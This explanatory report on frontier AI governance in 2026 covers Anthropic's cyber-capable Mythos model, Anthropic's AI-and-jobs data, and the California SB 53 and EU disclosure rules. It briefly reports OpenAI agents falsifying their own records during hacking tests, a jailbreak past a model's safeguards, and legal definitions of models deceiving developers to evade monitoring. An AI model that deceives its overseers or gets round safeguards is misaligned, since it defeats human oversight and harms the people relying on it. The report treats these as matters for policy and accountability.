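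Anthropic's own assessment did not set this off, but its April warning may have made the reaction stronger. The company had told everyone that an unguarded model of this kind was dangerous, so news that somebody had got past the guards was bound to sound serious. Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

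- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

The Amazon finding would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparisons are right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would have prevented the suspension, but the first point is hard to dispute. Withdrawing one model achieves little if other models can do the same work. The company also maintained throughout that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

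### How the warning has held up

Anthropic predicted in April that other models would soon have similar abilities, and by mid-May GPT-5.5 did. The British tests had left it partly open whether models could attack a real company. The break-in at Hugging Face then showed that they could.

It is harder to tell how much harm has followed. Software companies' security teams and the open-source community told the security firm VulnCheck that reports of flaws were overwhelming them. Some of these reports are good news, because defenders are among those searching for flaws. The harm depends on how many flaws attackers exploit, which would double if the number of known flaws doubled and attackers exploited the same share. Nobody can know how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

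Repairs have lagged far behind. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software by May, maintainers had fixed only 97, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. The company's public tally has grown since. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed these figures for all its models:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
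| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws had a fix, and users may not have installed it. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, so false alarms explain little of the delay. Most of the reports (3,225) went straight to maintainers without that review. Five months into the project, VulnCheck had calculated that only 9.8 per cent of findings had reached a maintainer. It counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, a narrower measure than the total above. People still have to confirm each flaw, report it to the right person and repair the code.

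The tally leaves out what partners fixed in their own products, where progress seems to have been faster. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Many open-source maintainers lack the staff that large companies can assign to this work. The restriction gave them about two months before Fable 5 made the same abilities publicly available with safeguards. A rule that only delays a model's release would not help much if the software stays vulnerable in the meantime. The clearinghouse in the June order is meant to address this problem, and later evidence suggests it may matter more than the 30 days of early access.

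### Whether the warning was marketing

Announcing that a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants once their free credits ran out. Quinn, a technology journalist, called the model "much-hyped" and thought it was still unclear whether it was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described, because the British tests had not shown that it could beat good defences.

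Some of Anthropic's presentation leaves it open to the charge. One of the three discoveries by the model featured on the launch page was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which automated tools had missed despite running the faulty line five million times. In a technical post published the same day, Anthropic conceded that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. Anthropic's emphasis also shifted with its interests. In April it stressed how far its model was ahead of others, and in June that other models could do everything in the Amazon report. Both statements can be true, because Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block its most dangerous abilities.

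Outsiders found much the same thing as Anthropic. The British institute measured a large improvement with its own tests, Mozilla found hundreds of flaws in its own browser, and security firms engaged by Anthropic confirmed most of the findings they reviewed. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) sided with the company in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A warning can be correct even if the company has a commercial motive for giving it, and the British government could judge the model's abilities without settling the question of motive. The Amazon finding is harder to judge from outside, because the public has only Anthropic's comparison with other models, the opinion of one expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, and Anthropic's summary of what the government's testers thought.

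## Anthropic's published data on AI and jobs

Anthropic could test whether Mythos Preview was able to break into software by giving it software to attack, but no such test can show whether AI will put people out of work. That depends on decisions by many employers over several years, and some of those decisions leave no trace, as when a manager doesn't replace someone who has left. But Anthropic has one kind of evidence that governments lack, its records of what people ask its models to do, and it has published figures from those records since February 2025.

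### An early warning from inside the company

In March 2026 Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, to study AI's effects on society and publish what it learns. The institute took about 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. One team tests the limits of models, another studies how people use them, and the third researches their effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic stressed in its announcement that the institute would have information that only the builders of frontier models have. In May, Anthropic (2026) promised more detailed and more frequent data on jobs, and said the institute would "try to be an early warning signal for significant change and disruption".

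The institute is part of Anthropic, so its researchers can use records that outside economists cannot get, but their employer sells the product they are studying. Anthropic expects the institute's work to influence the company's decisions and to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped write the research agenda.

A warning also has to come early. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard of AI use still listed 26 June as its last update, although the company was by then sampling conversations every day.

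### From conversations to occupations

Most of the figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on what people do with Claude. Earlier editions sampled seven days of traffic. According to *Anthropic Economic Index*, an outside guide to the data, a typical sample contained a million conversations from the chat service and a million transcripts from the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. The June 2026 edition, the latest, was the first to sample conversations from every day. In it, Anthropic (2026) reported that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have made tax work look far more exposed to AI than it normally is.

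To protect privacy, Anthropic anonymises the transcripts and has Claude answer set questions about them. Anthropic (2026) explained in January that these questions cover how complex the task was, whether it was for work, study or private life, how much the user left to the model, and whether the model succeeded. Because Anthropic publishes only totals, outsiders can check its arithmetic but not whether Claude interpreted the transcripts correctly. Claude is also assessing its own work when it answers the question about success.

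Claude also matches each conversation to one of roughly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The task determines the occupation regardless of who is asking, so a request for help charting a patient's vital signs counts towards nursing even if it comes from a student.

Anthropic then separates automation, in which the user hands over a task and gives little or no further input, from augmentation, in which the user and the model work on the task together. Automation includes single instructions, such as a request to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as when a user has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. In the first edition, 43 per cent of conversations were automation and 57 per cent augmentation.

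How much people delegate depends on the product as well as the task. In the June edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a single human prompt.

Anthropic also scores each occupation on "observed exposure", roughly the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), an occupation scores higher if people use Claude for its tasks at work, if more of that use is automated, and if the affected tasks make up more of the job. Programmers scored highest, at 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential*. Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematics, but people used Claude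 for only 33 per cent. A model could also help to authorise prescription refills, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing so.

### Marketing managers as an example

If a user asks Claude to plan the launch of a running shoe, Claude first classifies whether the request is for work, then matches it to a task that marketing managers do. Anthropic attaches that occupation's median US wage, $80 an hour. In the June edition, 44 per cent of the conversations that produced plans were for work and 49 per cent were personal, often travel itineraries or workout schedules. Conversations matched to marketing managers used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those matched to editors, who earn $37 an hour.

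The pattern held loosely across occupations. Conversations in the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third, mainly because users took 1.53 times as many turns and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic reasoned that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, AI looks more like a help to workers than a replacement.

That inference is weak, because the figures describe the task, not the person doing it. The user planning the launch might be a marketing manager who would once have asked a junior colleague for a first draft. The data would then show Claude assisting with well-paid work, even though the job at risk was the junior's. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users suggests that people often use Claude for tasks outside their occupation. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per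 cent of sessions.

### What the conversations leave out

The Index covers only Claude. If a company moves its customer service from Claude to one of OpenAI's models, AI use falls in the data even though nothing has changed for the workers. The API figures include only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so they miss customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Claude's users also differ from the US workforce. About 30 per cent of the survey's respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, and only 12 per cent were women.

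Trends are hard to interpret because Anthropic has changed its sampling, its questions and the version of Claude that answers them. If reported automation rises between two editions, users may be delegating more, or a new model may be classifying the same behaviour differently.

Conversations also don't show what the employer did next. A firm whose staff write reports twice as fast might dismiss some of them, hire fewer, hold down pay or sell more reports. To measure these effects, economists have to combine the Index with records of pay and employment. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this in a study for the asset manager Apollo, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared changes in pay and employment after 2023 across 321 occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. In the highly exposed occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, with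 no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter.

A Stanford study that used the Index estimated a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed jobs, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's own economists found no rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. The newsletter *The Entry Point Is Closing* noted that they did find a 14 per cent slowdown in hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations, though the result was barely statistically significant.

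These findings are compatible, because a fall in hiring of young workers can be too small to show up in an occupation's total. None of them proves that AI was the cause. For instance, if higher interest rates hurt software companies most, programmers would have done worse than nurses after 2022 even if nobody had used AI.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which helps states and employers prepare workers for AI, compared white-collar employment with its 2005 to 2019 growth trend. If that trend had continued, there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that employers had never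 hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

The size of the gap depends on the trend line. In an earlier estimate, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, Levanon, used growth from 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall twice as large. Levanon thought that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million, still more than the institute's later figure. The later estimate uses a longer period that includes the 2008 financial crisis, which probably makes the trend less steep, and the two estimates also seem to cover somewhat different groups of jobs.

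AI may explain only part of either number. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also pointed to higher interest rates and to companies reversing their heavy hiring during the pandemic. The timing supports these other explanations. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, so hardly any employer could yet have cut hiring because of it. AI could still have prolonged a decline that began for other reasons. Output in these industries kept growing as employment shrank, as economists would expect if AI were making workers more productive, but other improvements could have the same effect.

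The entry-level figures more directly suggest an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole had barely changed.

Official statistics provide a separate check on Anthropic's data. In November 2024, before the Index existed, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 18 occupations that it could reasonably expect AI to affect. Employment in them fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent, according to Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, the fall was 1.6 per cent. Employment of customer service representatives, who also rank near the top of Anthropic's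 exposure list, fell by about 130,000, or 4.8 per cent. The bureau does not sell AI products, but its figures were a year old when it published them.

### What Anthropic learned from employers

As an employer, Anthropic knows about the jobs it decided not to create. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) had access to its internal records for *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The company had tripled in size in a year, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer junior engineers. But in an April survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, a reason that logs of conversations with Claude could not have revealed.

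Anthropic's economists also interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. Employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of them, but about two-thirds had hired less because of AI, and ten had hired more, according to HeadTopics (2026), a news aggregator. Five had dismissed people who refused to use AI. The reduced hiring fits the Burning Glass account of jobs disappearing before anyone fills them. Customers who agree to an interview with their supplier are not a random sample of employers, and a manager may find it easier to blame a hiring freeze on AI than on weak sales.

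### Forecasts of what comes next

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned of a "white-collar bloodbath". Peter McCrory, an economist at the company, has been calmer. In a July essay he cited the Jevons paradox, in which making a product more cheaply raises demand for its inputs because people buy so much more of it. If AI made legal advice cheap enough, there might be more work for lawyers. Fortune (2026) objected that markets and workers need time to adjust in this way, while Amodei says that AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. McCrory also acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened.

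Amodei is describing the future and McCrory is describing the recent past, so both could be right. *The Entry Point Is Closing* adds that companies may be leaving junior posts empty because they believe Amodei. In that case, a developer's forecast would be causing some of the job losses it predicts, and the data could not distinguish those losses from ones caused by the technology itself.

In September the institute published Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a model of the US economy in 2030. It treats every job as a bundle of tasks that AI may speed up, take over or leave alone, and adds new tasks that AI creates. Users can enter their own assumptions or choose from three scenarios:

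| Scenario | AI's role | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of income | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | An effect like the internet's | +1.6% | 59.4% | Within historical range |
| Substantial | Able to do half of knowledge work | +8.3% | 56.1% | Within historical range |
| Extreme | Does nearly all knowledge work | +32.4% | 45.2% | Above typical recession levels |

In the extreme scenario, which would probably require AI that improves itself, knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10 per cent. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so they are not forecasts. A legislator can use them to see what follows from a given belief about AI, but not to judge how likely that belief is to be true.

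Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, and Anthropic listed the criticisms it had not yet dealt with. The model doesn't track individual workers, so it shows only roughly how much losing a job hurts them. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible.

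### The policies Anthropic supports with its research

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes different measures for three levels of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, the government would pay for training, insure workers against a fall in wages and reward firms that keep their staff. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance and might encourage companies to replace workers more slowly. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the government would need new taxes and perhaps a basic income. Anthropic also committed $350 million to research on such policies and to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. Brookings called Anthropic the first leading developer to publish an economic policy framework.

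The full version, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), cites both the company's own labour-market paper and the Stanford study. The two are not fully independent, because both use the Index to decide which jobs are exposed. The evidence for retraining is poor. Axios reported that a study of 23 million people in federal workforce programmes found that retraining rarely moved them into jobs less exposed to automation.

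The framework's thresholds also fit the evidence badly. Anthropic calls high unemployment the strongest signal that people are not sharing in AI's benefits, but so far the clearest signs of trouble are in hiring and pay. A graduate who takes a job in a café after failing to find one in an office does not count as unemployed. If Burning Glass is right about how the jobs disappear, many people could lose the start of a career before unemployment reached 10 per cent. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages, underemployment and how many people are in the labour force. It wants better-funded statistical agencies and more reporting on AI's effects, which would help whichever forecast turns out to be right.

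### When the seller chooses the measures

Anthropic earns more when people hand more work to its models. It also decides what counts as automation, which results to put first and when to publish. Here too it has to satisfy both investors and governments, and its June report included findings that would appeal to each. Users who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, though Anthropic conceded that AI enthusiasts may simply delegate more. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* pointed out that Anthropic published the study of its own workforce as it prepared to sell shares. A fivefold rise in code changes per engineer may be bad news for junior engineers, but it also makes Claude look more useful to potential customers.

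Still, Anthropic has published results that don't favour it, including the fall in its own junior hiring. It releases the Index data under an open licence (Anthropic, 2025), so anyone can analyse them. Edlich and Slok analysed them and concluded that firms were holding down wages, most of all for the lowest paid. But if Claude sorts conversations into the wrong occupations, the error will carry over into every study that relies on the Index, and reanalysing the data cannot correct it.

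Data from other companies would help. OpenAI published a study of how people use ChatGPT in September 2025, and Edlich and Slok also mention data from Microsoft and from Ramp, which issues company payment cards and can see what businesses spend on AI. RAISE US takes money from Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation, but its policy lab, which studies AI's effect on jobs, accepts no corporate funding. A statistical agency that collected usage data from every developer under one set of definitions could distinguish a customer who had stopped using AI from one who had switched from Claude to ChatGPT, which Anthropic cannot do with its own records.

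## Laws that require self-assessment in California and the European Union

Anthropic decides what to publish about AI and jobs, and it could stop publishing at any time. But for the most severe hazards, California and the European Union have made some self-assessment and reporting compulsory. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on publication. The European rules require developers to send fuller reports to a regulator, but less of that information becomes public.

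### The argument for compulsory disclosure

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on the same risks. He then asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to advise the state on what to do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, argued for an approach it called "trust but verify".

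Part of the argument comes from industries whose own researchers discovered a hazard early. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

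Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers should have to publish information about their risks and safeguards, and that outsiders should be able to check it. They thought publication alone was not enough, because tobacco companies had misled the public even when good evidence was available. They argued that thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs, that their more varied backgrounds lead them to notice different problems, and that they have no commercial ties to the developer. But developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, so the group also recommended legal protection for outside researchers.

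The group often preferred publication to confidential reporting, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms before governments do. Much remained unpublished in 2024, when an index of 14 developers gave them average scores of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society.

The comparison with oil and tobacco companies is limited because those companies knew about the hazard and hid it, whereas a developer may not know. Anthropic could not have disclosed in February that its contractors' platforms lacked safeguards, because it had not yet found out. This problem was one of the main reasons Bommasani and colleagues wanted outside assessment. California's legislators then removed compulsory outside assessment from the bill.

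### What SB 53 requires

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose that date to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025, legislators had dropped the audits to reduce opposition. According to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and ended the requirement that developers publish their assessments of risk from internal deployment. Anthropic supported the bill, and several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

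California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model, or started training one, using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million including their affiliates. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and its handling of risks from internal deployment. The law sets no standards that these measures must meet.

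When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The company may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

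Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

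- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three categories require actual harm, partly because legislators narrowed the definitions late in the process. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth category could have covered it. That category excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is a narrower exclusion than the one in the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which would exempt all structured testing. OpenAI was testing its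 agents' hacking ability, not their honesty, so the exclusion might not have applied when the agents falsified their own records. But OpenAI could still have argued that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The new whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

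Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. Contractors are clearly left out, though any of the workers on Anthropic's contractor platforms might have noticed that the models answered questions they should have refused. But the law helps ordinary employees more than the narrow definition suggests. A large developer now breaks the law when it breaks its own framework, so any employee who reports this can rely on California's general whistleblower law. This partly addresses the 2024 open letter's complaint that whistleblower protections covered only illegal acts.

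Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

### What the public and the state see of one launch

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The company's safety framework was already public. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) said that the company was treating the model as "High" capability in biology, but that the model did not reach that level in AI self-improvement. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model rated high for cybersecurity risk.

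OpenAI also used its Codex models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* quotes the company as having disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. If OpenAI assessed whether that kind of use could contribute to a catastrophe, it had to send the state a summary, but did not have to publish one. For a launch like this, information reaches people as follows:

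| Information | The public | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published version | Published version |
| Risk assessments for the release | Summary in the system card | Summary in the system card |
| Assessments of risk from internal deployment | Nothing required | Confidential summary |
| Critical safety incidents | Anonymised annual report | Individual reports |
| Full test records and redacted text | Nothing required | Nothing required |

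Cal OES therefore knows more than the public about internal deployment, but does not routinely receive better evidence about the released model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal that developers use to submit their summaries and incident reports, and that members of the public can also use to report incidents. Only staff with a specific need may read the material on internal deployment, which is exempt from California's public records law.

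Legislators may not see the summaries on internal deployment either, even if one reveals a serious new hazard to Cal OES. The statute expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no similar provision for these summaries and does not require a public digest of them.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

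Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, called the case a possible first test of the statute.

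OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was unambiguous.

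Whoever was right, the framework's unclear wording gave OpenAI a defence. If the framework had plainly required the safeguards, the company would have had to add them, change the framework or risk a penalty. Lawyers at other developers could reasonably conclude that their companies should make weaker or vaguer commitments.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that commits it to almost nothing. The law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, unless the company promised to do so in its framework. A company can also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of the framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. SB 53 would allow a change like Anthropic's rewording of its weapons threshold in May 2026, if the company explained it.

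Supporters of the law reply that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for this reason. Even a weak framework is public, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with a competitor's. Bommasani and colleagues expected this to produce a "race to the top", especially if outsiders verified the companies' claims. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

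*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, offers another defence of SB 53, that the law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues (2026) write that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. They accept that SB 53 should not be the last step. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI, so people who helped design this approach now work for the state and for companies the law covers.

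The Codex dispute supports both positions. Outsiders found the apparent breach in less than a week because they could compare two public documents, and under the law their complaint could have legal consequences. But they could not check OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, on which its defence depended, though an auditor might have been able to. The audits that legislators dropped would still have tested only whether a company was keeping its promises, so they would not have stopped it from making weak ones.

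### How the European rules differ

The EU's AI Act directly requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

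The Code requires every signatory to consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A signatory therefore can't leave out cyberattacks, which Anthropic omits from its own risk reports. Signatories still choose their own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

A signatory gives its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also submit a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, though it may get a short extension if it sends an interim version. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes its safeguards and evaluations, and includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests. In the invented payroll test, an official might have seen from such samples that nobody was defending the network.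 The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions. Companies must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model, in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also proceed without them if it searched early and properly but found nobody qualified, but then it must take the extra uncertainty into account. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved.

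The public may see less in Europe than in California, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive details. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) drew the same contrast, noting that the EU requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators. An official can question a company about the full report, but a group like the Midas Project may have little published material to compare. Companies that operate in both places must follow both sets of rules, so their Californian documents partly fill the gap in public information, and their European ones give at least one regulator a fuller account.

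The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission could also find that a company had failed to reduce a systemic risk even if it had kept every promise in its framework, which California's Attorney General cannot do under SB 53.

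The European rules also have a gap. A company must submit a Model Report when it puts a model on the market, so an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2 may never have its own report.

### What companies could disclose about internal models

The Code requires companies to describe how they have used a model, including in developing and overseeing other models. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments. Neither specifies which facts about internal deployment a company must give, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out. Its proposals cover four subjects and are specific enough for an official to use as a questionnaire:

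- Capabilities: whether the internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- Use: which tasks the model does, whether it works for minutes or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safeguards: what monitoring is in place, and whether staff have deliberately tried to make the model fool it.
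- Governance: which uses the company forbids, how many employees have access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Some of these answers would have revealed problems that the companies later reported. For example, a regulator who asked OpenAI in June 2026 how it responded to worrying behaviour could have learned that staff had no clear rule for when to stop a test.

Companies have reasonable objections. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal work could reveal that a new model is coming, and might prompt competitors to speed up their research. Under the proposal, companies could publish only rounded or relative figures, delay publication, or give the sensitive numbers to a regulator in confidence. Running difficult tests repeatedly is also expensive, so companies could report scores after each major update and at least every 90 days. But the most capable models score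 close to the maximum on some of these tests, which makes the scores less informative. The proposal acknowledges that, even with confidentiality, companies may be deterred by the possibility that a regulator will dislike what it learns.

### New York and Illinois

The stricter version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The amended act looks much more like SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

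The amended act requires companies to describe how they use third parties, but not to hire any. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, notes that a rigorous evaluator and a consultant who only completes a checklist would satisfy it equally well. Schwab wants the new office to accredit assessors, who would repeat the company's tests, attack its safeguards and judge whether its framework is adequate. Under this proposal, confidentiality agreements could not keep the findings from the regulator. Judging the framework would address the problem of weak promises most directly, but Schwab acknowledges that no authoritative standard for doing so exists yet.

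Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI says the laws in all three states are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan had separately proposed mandatory third-party audits. Some proposals in Congress would override parts of these state laws.

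### Enforcement so far

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny an investigation into the Midas Project's complaint. He did announce a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September his office subpoenaed OpenAI about the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly. The office argued in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers must prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. The week before the subpoena, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company said it looked forward to providing information and had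 strengthened its safeguards.

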